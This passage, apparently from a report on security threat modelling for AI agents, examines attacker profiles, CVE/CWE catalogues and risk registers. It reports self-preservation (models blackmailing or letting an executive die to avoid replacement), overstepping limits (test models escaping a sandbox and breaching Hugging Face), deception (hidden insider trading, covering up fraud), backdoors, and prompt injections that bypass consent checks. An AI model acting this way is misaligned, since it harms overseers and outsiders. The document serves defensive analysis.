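In a more extreme scenario, an executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

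The main criticism, which Anthropic also makes, is that the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately left the models a choice "between failure and harm", and said that real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising the problem with someone. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". A blackmail rate of 96% is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office, and it was measured on models from 2025.

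It is also unclear whether the results show intent. Martin and Mercer had already raised this problem about earlier experiments, including one in which a model traded shares on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. The model was told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it was also given the goal of making money. A person would probably understand that the disapproval took priority. Martin and Mercer argue that the model may have failed to infer this, which would explain the result without any plan to deceive.

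The experiments do show that a model can take a harmful action that nobody asked for. A team could hardly have guessed that a model would act to avoid replacement, but the permissions field of its profile would have shown that it could read private emails and send messages, which is enough for blackmail. The deterrence field would have been misleading, because the threat of losing their jobs deters many employees, while here the threat of replacement was part of what led to the blackmail.

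Anthropic tested whether agents would harm people who represented a company's legitimate interests. A follow-up, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), tests what agents do when the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports agents that covered up fraud and violent crime. This behaviour fits the insider profile less well, because an agent that hides a crime for its employer may appear loyal, and many of its victims are outside the organisation that the CERT definition is meant to protect.

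#### The Hugging Face incident

A real intrusion provided stronger evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them to do this, and they were looking for the test answers. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

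OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time or is limited by human attention and coordination. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when a team assesses them separately. For an attacker profile, this means the skill and resources fields can no longer be based on what a group of people could manage.

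The motive field would have helped even less. The agents were insiders at OpenAI and outsiders at Hugging Face, whose security team had little reason to prepare for an intruder trying to pass a test. A profile based on criminals or foreign governments might have led to some of the right defences, because the agents used similar techniques, but it would have got the motive wrong.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting a result by unintended means.

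After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. That is reassuring about the product, but it makes it hard to specify a motive in an attacker profile. The same model can behave very differently depending on its task, its instructions and the messages it receives, so a profile of the model alone would leave out much of what influences its behaviour.

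### An insider that no test can detect

Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security introduces the "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against people's intentions because its training went wrong, with no outside adversary. Such an agent passes its safety tests and works correctly while people are monitoring it, but behaves harmfully in new conditions. Chu compares it to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and concludes from this that no test before deployment can detect the threat.

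Chu defines the insider as an agent that behaves correctly in every situation the tests cover but harmfully in some situation it meets in use. It follows that none of the tests can expose it, whatever they cover. If the testers add a situation that does expose the agent, it no longer counts as an insider. Chu acknowledges this with the words "by definition", but then presents the result as an insight for governance. The result gives no information about how well tests detect harmful agents.

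It would be more useful to know how often harmful models pass the tests that developers actually run. Researchers could investigate this by planting faults in some models, giving them to testers along with normal ones, and counting how many of the faulty models the testers found. Chu's statement would be true whether they found 5% or 95%.

Chu cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden triggers in models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. This shows that a known fault can survive an attempt to remove it, but not whether testers can find an unknown one. The researchers also planted the fault on purpose, whereas Chu's threat needs no adversary. Chu adds that the number of possible triggers is unlimited, so nobody can try them all. That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that tests never find anything.

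The claim also depends on what counts as a test. Chu's definition concerns behaviour, but Chu recommends looking for dormant triggers through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A developer could do this before deployment and, if it worked, detect an agent that had behaved perfectly in every trial.

Chu divides the threat into drift and dormant triggers, a distinction that is useful for choosing defences. With drift, the agent's behaviour changes gradually after deployment, so the company might notice by comparing the share of claims the agent approves each month. With a dormant trigger, the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears. A limit on payments would reduce the loss in both cases, even if the company didn't know which kind it had.

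The survey's attacker profiles show how poorly the usual form fits a model acting as an insider. For each kind of attack, Chu records the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For the agentic insider, Chu lists the position as "None (emergent from training)" and the knowledge as "N/A". "None" is an odd entry, because an insider is defined by its position inside the organisation. In the case of the expense agent, the company also knows that position better than any other part of the profile.

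### Whether the profile needs a motive

#### Treating the model like any other insider

Some security researchers would give a model much the same attacker profile as a human insider. Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They recommend testing models in the conditions where the government will use them, monitoring them continuously and specifying which behaviour would lose them their access. Martin and Mercer similarly divide protective measures into those taken before an organisation trusts an insider and those taken afterwards.

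Treating the model as an insider is practical because large organisations already have insider programmes with staff and procedures. It also encourages a company to ask about the model's tendencies. Delaney and colleagues recommend "honeypot" tests, which give a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. The expense company could test its agent with a few claims that would be easy to overpay and a message saying that the payment log was switched off.

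But much of the procedure for vetting people has no clear equivalent for AI systems. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. They admit that checks on a job applicant's criminal record, debts or associates do not map directly onto an AI system. "Functionally indistinguishable" is also too strong, because deterrence works on human insiders and may not work on models. Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test won't necessarily do so in use.

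Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the insider comparison prominent. *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that he told a Commonwealth Bank event in November, "We need to treat some of these models as insider risk". He had explained why the month before in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so a model can be an insider risk without being "necessarily malicious".

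Nadella's recommendations rely very little on a motive. He wants companies to limit what a model can access, keep records it cannot alter, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. The controls should sit outside the model, and no model should be the only check on its own work. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and starts with containment. He uses the word "insider" but leaves most of the insider's profile blank.

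#### Avoiding talk of intent

Shostack would rather people stopped attributing intent to models. Anthropomorphization, or treating something non-human as human, is one of the eight threats in *PHANTOM-B*. He warns that people who think of a model as a person may expect it to feel guilt and avoid whatever causes it. They may also expect that telling it not to do something will make it less likely to do it, when the instruction might have the opposite effect.

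This is a good warning for the expense company, which might otherwise assume that writing "never approve a false claim" in the agent's instructions solves the problem. Even developers use this kind of language. According to Axios, OpenAI described the models in the Hugging Face incident as "hyperfocused", which doesn't help a defender decide what to change. The finding about impossible tasks is more useful because a developer can remove such tasks.

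Shostack may underestimate how much instructions can do, though. In OpenAI's later test, the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software together were associated with a more than hundredfold drop. OpenAI did not separate the effects of the two, but the result makes it hard to dismiss instructions altogether. A threat model that leaves out intent should also still record tendencies. The company needs to know if a model approved 3% of false claims in testing, and recording that does not attribute feelings to the model.

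#### Asking only what the access allows

The remaining option is to ignore motive and ask what the worst output could do with the agent's access. The expense agent can order a wrong payment or mislead the manager whether the model misreads a receipt, follows an injected instruction or has learned a bad behaviour in training. The team can set a payment limit without first settling whether a model can want something. This also fits the advice to treat a model as an untrusted component.

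The drawback is that access alone rules out very few threats. The agent could in principle pay every employee the maximum every day, or write an insulting message to the manager, and a profile was supposed to help the team choose between such threats. The company can rank them by the size of the loss and by how often the relevant behaviour appears in tests. This ranking takes the model's tendencies into account without letting the team dismiss a large loss just because the model seems to have no reason to cause it.

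An agent can also have more access in practice than it has been granted, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A team therefore has to consider the agent's skill as well as its permissions, especially if it can write and run code. The expense agent can only read claims, send messages and order payments, so its permissions are a better guide to what it can do.

Delaney and colleagues object that access controls will not be enough in the long run. They expect very capable models to have both the means and the opportunity to do harm, and call it a "fragile defense" to rely only on controls if such a model is misaligned. They think evidence about motive will eventually matter most, but admit that it is hard to get, partly because models sometimes behave well only while being evaluated. For a company with an expense agent, access is the better place to start because the company can change it today.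 A developer building a much more capable model has more reason to study the model's tendencies too, and more ability to change them.

#### The administrator of 1999

The access-based approach is close to how Kohnfelder and Garg dealt with the rogue administrator. They advised limiting privileges and keeping everyday work out of administrator accounts whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, so a team did not need to know what the administrator wanted.

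Limiting privileges works well for the expense agent, which does not need unlimited authority to pay. Separating its payment authority from risky everyday work is harder. A company can tell an administrator not to browse the web from a powerful account, and discipline one who does, but the agent has to read outside text to do its job. The company therefore has to separate reading from paying in software, as CaMeL does.

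So the assumption that harm comes from an adversary the team can describe holds for the dishonest salesperson, but not for the agent's model. The 1999 article dealt with administrators without relying on that assumption. Teams that later built their methods around attackers made it harder to see a threat the article had already described.

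## Vulnerability catalogues: can a model's behaviour be an entry?

The expense company can limit its own agent's access, but many other companies may use the same model or the same software around it. Security teams share what they know about flaws in common products through public catalogues. These catalogues rely on the assumption that each flaw is discrete and that a team can fix it.

### What CVE, CWE and CVSS record

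CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in particular products. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains both. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which are only three of STRIDE's six properties. A full entry names the vendor, the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw, and usually adds its CWE type, a CVSS score and the version that fixes it. Vendors often write the entries for their own products.

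CWE arranges its types from abstract to specific. If the expense agent's summary contains code that runs in the manager's browser, the type is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, which long predates language models.

A formula calculates a CVSS score from an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions. In version 3.1, the analyst records whether an attacker can reach the product over a network, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person has to take part. The analyst also records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS for reasons like this.

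### One flaw from ticket to patch

Mattermost, a workplace messaging program, has an AI plugin with a tool that lets a language model fetch information from Jira, a program for tracking tasks. GCVE's *CWE-1426* includes the full record of CVE-2025-31363, a flaw in this tool. The plugin did not limit which internet domains the model could contact through it. Someone with an ordinary account could therefore use prompt injection to get data from a server that the victim could reach, which made the plugin a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

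Juho Forsén found the flaw, and Mattermost opened an internal ticket. Its advisory has a 2024 number, so the company had probably known about the problem for months when it reserved a CVE number on 8 April 2025. It published the entry on 16 April and told customers to update to one of four releases. The flaw scored 3.0 because the attack was complicated, needed an account and the victim's participation, and exposed little information. CISA added later that day that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

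This entry is useful because the flaw is a missing restriction in ordinary code. A customer can compare version numbers and know whether to update. The record doesn't name the model, and Mattermost did not have to make any model better at resisting injections to fix the flaw.

Some entries are even more precise. In *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), the entry for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent, identifies the faulty function, its file and the code change that fixed it. Other entries are less complete, such as the one for OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions, which lists no fixed version. A flaw can therefore enter the catalogue before anyone has repaired it, but its entry still identifies the affected product.

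### An entry for a wrong approval

Suppose the expense company's testers submit the same false claim 100 times. In the claim, an employee describes a restaurant bill as a client dinner, but the receipt lists three children's meals. The agent sends the claim to the manager 98 times and approves it twice. Someone writing a CVE entry for this would struggle with nearly every field.

| Field | Mattermost flaw | Wrong approval |
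|---|---|---|
| Vendor and product | Mattermost | The model, the software around it or the company's spending rules, each with a different owner |
| Affected versions | 10.5.0, 10.4.0 to 10.4.2, and 9.11.0 to 9.11.9 | The model's version, plus the instructions, settings and rules it ran with |
| Flaw | No limit on the domains that the model can ask to contact | Unknown; only the result is known |
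| CWE type | CWE-1426 | CWE-1434 comes closest |
| CVSS score | 3.0 | 3.1 or 4.3, almost regardless of the error rate |
| Solution | Update to a fixed release | No release known to remove the behaviour |

A model's version number is too little information for the version field, because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions and software, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident. An entry for "version 5 of the model" could therefore be badly wrong for most companies using version 5.

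#### Reproducing the error

If the agent wrongly approves the claim with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, a second team that repeats the 100 runs has a 13% chance of seeing no wrong approvals, and would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Given two errors in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2% and 7%.

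Confirming a repair is harder. If the developer retrains the model and the agent then makes no errors in 100 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, so the retraining might have achieved nothing. Testers would need about 1,500 error-free runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2%. MITRE's *CWE-1427* recommends running each test case several times, and testing again whenever a model's weights change. Several runs would find a frequent fault but would usually miss one this rare.

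The company could make the model repeatable at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen. The agent would then handle this receipt the same way every time, so an error could go into the catalogue with exact instructions for reproducing it. But the model might still be wrong about some share of other receipts, and the company would learn little about the rest by fixing one.

#### Scoring the error

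CVSS can score the wrong approval. The employee submits the claim over a network, needs only an ordinary account and no help from anyone else, and the attack slightly compromises the ledger's integrity. Those inputs give 4.3, the same score that the REMS flaw received for a small loss of confidentiality. An analyst could instead rate the attack complexity as high because the success rate is low, which gives 3.1.

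But no field records how often the agent approves the false claim. An agent that approved it in 60 runs out of 100 would get the same 4.3 as one that approved it every time. The score also depends on counting an incorrect approval as a loss of integrity. It treats the employee as the attacker, so there is no attack to score when the agent misreads an honest receipt.

### The three newer weakness types

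MITRE has added three CWE entries that cover parts of this problem.

| Entry | Weakness | May analysts use it to label real flaws? | CVEs citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | Software does not properly check a generative model's output | Discouraged | 3 in July 2026 |
| CWE-1427 | Software builds prompts so that a model confuses outside text with the developer's instructions | Allowed | 29 in November 2026 |
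| CWE-1434 | A model runs with settings that cause too many errors | Allowed | No clear example as of September 2025 |

#### CWE-1426: unchecked output

CWE-1426 is the entry closest to the idea that a model's outputs are an attack surface, but MITRE tells analysts not to use it for real vulnerabilities. MITRE's reason, given in *CWE-1426*, is that the entry may change as researchers understand these weaknesses better. MITRE also warns that people may misapply the entry, since it covers only the checking of outputs and not everything that can be wrong with them. A working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024, and MITRE chose to publish it quickly and add to it later. GCVE's *CWE 1426* shows the same advice still in place two years later.

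MITRE suggests classifying most prompt injection under CWE-77, the older type for command injection. If software runs a model's output as code, MITRE suggests CWE-94, code injection. It reasons that many of these flaws are familiar ones in which the dangerous text arrives through a model.

Vendors have used CWE-1426 anyway, and one of the three cases supports MITRE's worry about misuse. In that case, a second Mattermost flaw, the plugin did not enforce access permissions, so users could find out when other people had read a channel. That sounds like an ordinary permissions fault labelled as an AI weakness.

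#### CWE-1427: badly built prompts

Use of CWE-1427 is growing. GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 CVEs in October 2026, and CIRCL listed 29 a month later. Neither figure includes all prompt injection flaws, since EchoLeak, for example, was classified as command injection.

Several of the flaws are in software that lets a model's output switch off a safety check. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools required a person's consent before an agent ran Python code, but a crafted prompt could make the agent pass along a setting that skipped this step. Amazon scored the flaw 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, and fixed it in version 0.8.5. In MoviePilot, a web page could lead the model to request a dangerous command with "confirm_dangerous" already set to true. The expense agent's system would have a similar flaw if the payment order had a "manager approved" box and the payment service trusted whatever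 the agent put in it, but an engineer could find and remove that box.

MITRE's example of a repair is also easy to carry out. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and a user appends a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots to one of the entry numbers. The repair is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because a valid input has a fixed form, which an employee's note about a dinner lacks.

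MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, which seems too optimistic for free text, given how well adaptive attackers did against filters. In another of its examples, the developer protects a secret by telling the model not to reveal it. MITRE calls the risk "significantly mitigated" but adds that keeping the secret out of the instructions would be better, which is right because a model cannot reveal a secret it never receives.

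#### CWE-1434: settings that cause errors

MITRE's *CWE-1434* is the only one of the three about an error rate. It describes a product whose model settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Its example is a coding assistant with its temperature set to 1.5, above the default of 1, making it more likely to invent package names. MITRE recommends a lower temperature, such as 0.2, and a separate check that each package exists and comes from a trusted source.

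CWE-1434 does not define an unacceptable error rate, and probably could not, because 2 wrong approvals in 100 might be tolerable for $20 lunches and disastrous for medical prescriptions. It also places the fault in the settings. If the expense agent makes the same share of errors at every temperature, the company has no wrong setting to correct. MITRE suggests that the weakness may be under-reported because researchers tend to record the damage, such as malicious code running, and often cannot see a product's settings.

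#### Mostly ordinary flaws

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026) lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Only four are specific to AI. These are the three newer entries and an older one about altered images or sounds that fool a recognition system. The other 13 are common faults such as missing authorisation and unnecessary privileges. This is more evidence that STRIDE and the older catalogues cover the software around a model fairly well.

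MITRE argues that CWE mostly describes insecure behaviour, which may come from code, configuration or training data, so it does not accept that a fault in a model is different in kind. On this view, the expense agent's wrong approvals could have a CWE type even if nobody could write a useful CVE entry for them.

### Whether a model should have its own CVE

NVIDIA, whose security researchers test AI systems, argues that CVEs nearly always belong to applications and to frameworks, the software that loads and runs models. It compares jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, to SQL injection on a website that lets visitors extract data. The database is working as designed, and the fault is in the site that gave visitors such free access. Similarly, when a jailbreak succeeds, "The model applies its parameters as trained", and the fault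 is in the application that did not detect or limit the request.

NVIDIA holds that "CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses" and proposes two tests for a model-level CVE. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never pass either test. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or mislead it, so an entry for each model would repeat the same warning.

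The comparison with a database is imperfect because a database has a specification, so an engineer can check whether a query returned the right rows. A model always applies its parameters as trained, so if that counted as correct behaviour, no output could ever be a fault. Making the application responsible also helps only where it can catch the bad output. The payment service can refuse a large order, but no code in the expense system can reliably recognise a misleading summary.

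The second test is better, though some model behaviour could pass it. Suppose an update to the model raises the agent's wrong approvals from 2% to 9%. The problem is specific to one version, and an identifier would help customers decide to go back to the previous version. The entry would more likely fail the first test, because no confidentiality or availability is lost, and integrity covers wrong approvals only if the term means correctness. So the assumption that every harm violates a security property is as much of an obstacle here as the assumption that flaws are discrete.

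NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned. If a downloaded model produces gibberish after a particular phrase, as Souly and colleagues' models did, users can identify the file, reproduce the fault and delete the file. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to treat this as a supply-chain problem and check where models come from. The exception suggests that NVIDIA objects mainly to listing tendencies with no discrete cause, and that whether the fault is inside the model matters less.

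#### OpenAI's policy

Under a similar policy published that November, OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes problems of "behavior or content", including jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

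OpenAI also generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its own servers. Customers mainly use CVEs to learn what they need to update, and they have nothing to update when the provider repairs its servers, a reason that has little to do with AI. But Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, and the public record is one reason people can still study it. If the expense company rents a model from OpenAI, the policy excludes the wrong approvals both as model behaviour and as a server-side issue. The company might never learn that the model had been unusually bad at checking claims in March, which it would want to know before deciding whether to audit that month's payments.

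### What AI vendors agree to hear about

Most other vendors have said less than OpenAI. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each company's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw. They checked bug bounty platforms, search results and the companies' own sites. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

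The researchers then sorted the relevant text from those 48 companies into themes. Two of the researchers separately coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816). The table shows how many times the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a traditional security goal, such as authorisation | 29 | 3 |
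| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The share of companies that accept reports falls from about 90% for traditional flaws to 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. These percentages are imprecise, since two more companies accepting jailbreak reports would raise the last figure to 45%. They also cover only companies that mention AI flaws at all. The general order is more reliable. Vendors are more willing to receive reports of a problem the more it resembles a traditional security flaw, which fits the pattern in CVE and CWE.

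The reasons for exclusion bear on whether flaws are discrete and fixable. Policies cited a lack of demonstrable impact eight times, expected model behaviour seven times, poor reproducibility five times, low risk four times and the impossibility of a patch twice. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI some that "cannot be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because fully preventing them may be infeasible. Vendors therefore object more often that a behaviour is harmless or normal than that they cannot fix it. An approved family dinner has a clear cost, which removes the most common objection, but a vendor could still reply that models sometimes make mistakes.

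A company that excludes a problem from its bug bounty may still address it. Eight vendors offer a separate channel for AI issues. Among 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws. Journalists and users submit many of the reports, so the database probably over-represents newsworthy harms. Even so, a company that relied on vendors' disclosure programmes to learn about its model would miss many of the problems people report.

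### Recording measurements instead of flaws

Piao and colleagues cite several proposals for wider disclosure, with standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports to everyone who uses an affected model. Some would cover bias and misuse as well as security flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already accepts reports that CVE would not.

AVID's *Database* distinguishes reports, which document single occurrences, from vulnerabilities, which are recurring failures. A report can be a "measurement", with data and a metric, or a "detection", which is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. The 2 wrong approvals in 100 would qualify as a measurement. If the company decided in advance to tolerate no more than 1%, a larger test could turn the result into a detection. The threshold would then serve the purpose that a broken line of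 code serves in CVE, although somebody has to choose it.

AVID's contents show both the value of this approach and its limits. The first 58 reports of 2026 restate CVE entries. Most of the next 60 or so record jailbreaks, such as one that asks for a haiku and another that imitates a fortune cookie. Many of these jailbreaks worked on more than one model, which supports NVIDIA's point that these weaknesses are common to models in general. Other reports give one model's results on a long series of automated attacks, and such results can differ between models. AVID has not yet published any vulnerabilities in its current format, and it says the definition of an AI vulnerability "is still evolving".

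#### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Vendors and governments may need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is even if nobody can fix it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly used a jailbreak to make the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests then showed that several weaker models could do the same. The controls ended within weeks, and Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

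Analysts score a jailbreak on four things and add up the results:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

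If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. Analysts may raise the final level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a fix is unlikely soon, so the scale accounts for flaws that the developer cannot fix.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. A CJS level therefore needs revising as other tools improve, and it measures the jailbreak's effect on the world more than any property of the model.

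Resilient Cyber considers the four criteria a good start but objects that they leave out what the jailbroken model can access. A jailbreak would get the same level whether the model is a customer-service chatbot or an agent that controls a company's servers. The article also questions whether AI companies should own the scale that rates their models, and prefers a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI scoring system. The article's author is a founding member of that project. The objection about access is sound regardless of that affiliation, and CVSS has the same weakness, because its base score doesn't reflect what a particular customer uses the product for.

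The scale would not be useful for the expense agent because it rates jailbreaks only on the help they give with hacking. A jailbreak that made the agent approve every family dinner would be CJS-0, and an error with no jailbreak could not be scored.

The assumption that flaws are discrete and fixable therefore holds for most AI flaws with CVE entries, and for a poisoned model file, but not for a tendency to make mistakes. The expense company can still write a proper entry for part of its problem: "The payment service does not compare each order with the amount on the claim form." This entry names a product, and the flaw it describes appears the same way in every test and has an obvious repair. The entry would not cover the family dinner, because the amount on that form is correct.

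## Risk registers: likelihood, severity and shared causes

The expense company can use a risk register to record the possibility that the agent mistakes a family dinner for a client dinner, which doesn't belong in a vulnerability catalogue. The register is a table with one row for each thing that could go wrong, even if no attacker or repairable flaw is involved. Each row gives a likelihood, a severity, a response and a person responsible for it.

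### What a row contains

The risk register template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, has fields for a risk's description, category, likelihood, impact, planned response and priority. It also has a field for an exposure rating, which combines likelihood and impact, usually by multiplying them. Under US government guidance that NIST quotes, a register should also name the risk's owner.

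A full risk description covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the likely result. In NIST's example, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and takes a company's financial systems offline. The example involves no attacker, so a register can also record the wrong approval, which STRIDE and attacker profiles handle badly.

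A risk register can also include harm to outsiders. NIST ties cybersecurity risk to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, much as CVE does, but counts harm to individuals and other organisations among the effects. A company-wide register also includes legal and reputational risks, so it could list the agent's false accusation that the restaurant issued fake receipts. However, a blank register gives a team little help in finding such risks.

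### Three rows for the expense agent

Suppose the agent handles 24,000 claims a year, and the company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years | Under $100 |
| 2 | Once in ten years to once a year | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 times a year | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times a year | $10,000 to $100,000 |
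| 5 | More than 100 times a year | Over $100,000 |

The company writes one row for an outsider who steals the agent's credential for the payment service, and another for an employee who hides an instruction in a receipt. The last row covers errors that involve no attacker, such as the model misreading a total or approving an honest claim that the rules don't allow. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss each time | Expected loss a year | Score | Owner | Response |
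|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Once in 20 years | $200,000 | $10,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Head of IT security | Pay only into salary accounts |
| Injected receipt | Twice a year | $3,000 | $6,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Agent's developer | Require the manager's signature above $200 |
| Wrong approval, no attacker | 48 times a year | $250 | $12,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Head of finance | Compare each order with the claim form |

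The injected receipt has the highest score and the lowest expected loss.

### Why the scores mislead

Ranking errors like this are a known problem with risk matrices, which turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. If frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in the three rows above, the ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

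Part of the trouble comes from multiplying the two scores. Each step up the company's scale means roughly ten times more, so adding them makes more sense. Every row then scores 6, which is reasonable because the losses differ by at most a factor of two. But the scale is still coarse. A row that scores 3 for both likelihood and severity could mean anything from one $1,000 loss a year to ten $10,000 losses, a hundredfold difference. According to Cox, a typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

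Severity bands are hard to choose as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, the researchers first set the threshold for "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion. After a pilot, they raised it to $100 billion because some estimates of current damage already exceeded $10 billion. Their "severe" band still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to neither band.

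The same study suggests a better way to fill in the severity column, using a probability distribution instead of one score. Most wrong approvals might cost the expense company less than $100, while an occasional misread receipt costs $4,752, and an average of $250 would not show that difference.

The scores also look more exact than they are. The company estimates two successful injections a year by guessing that employees will make 40 attempts and that 5% will work. With 4 attempts the row would score 6, and with 400 it would score 12. The company probably has no good evidence for choosing 40 attempts rather than 4 or 400.

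*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a critical review, acknowledges that people like matrices because they are simple and take almost no data to fill in. The owner and response columns are useful whatever the score. But a range in dollars takes little more effort to write down than a score, and it shows how uncertain the company is.

### Where the likelihood comes from

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of evidence: past incidents, experiments and expert judgement. The company can estimate the risk of a stolen credential from other companies' breaches. For the injected receipt, it can test how often an injection works, but it has to guess how many employees will try one. Its estimate for the wrong approval depends mostly on tests of the model.

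Suppose the company runs 3,000 old receipts through the agent and finds six wrong approvals, or 1 in 500. The estimate of 48 wrong approvals a year comes from that rate. Because the test found so few errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 104.

Suppose the developer then improves the model, and 3,000 new tests produce no errors. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* error-free tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/*n*, or about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 tests. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test runs would produce no errors.

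| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

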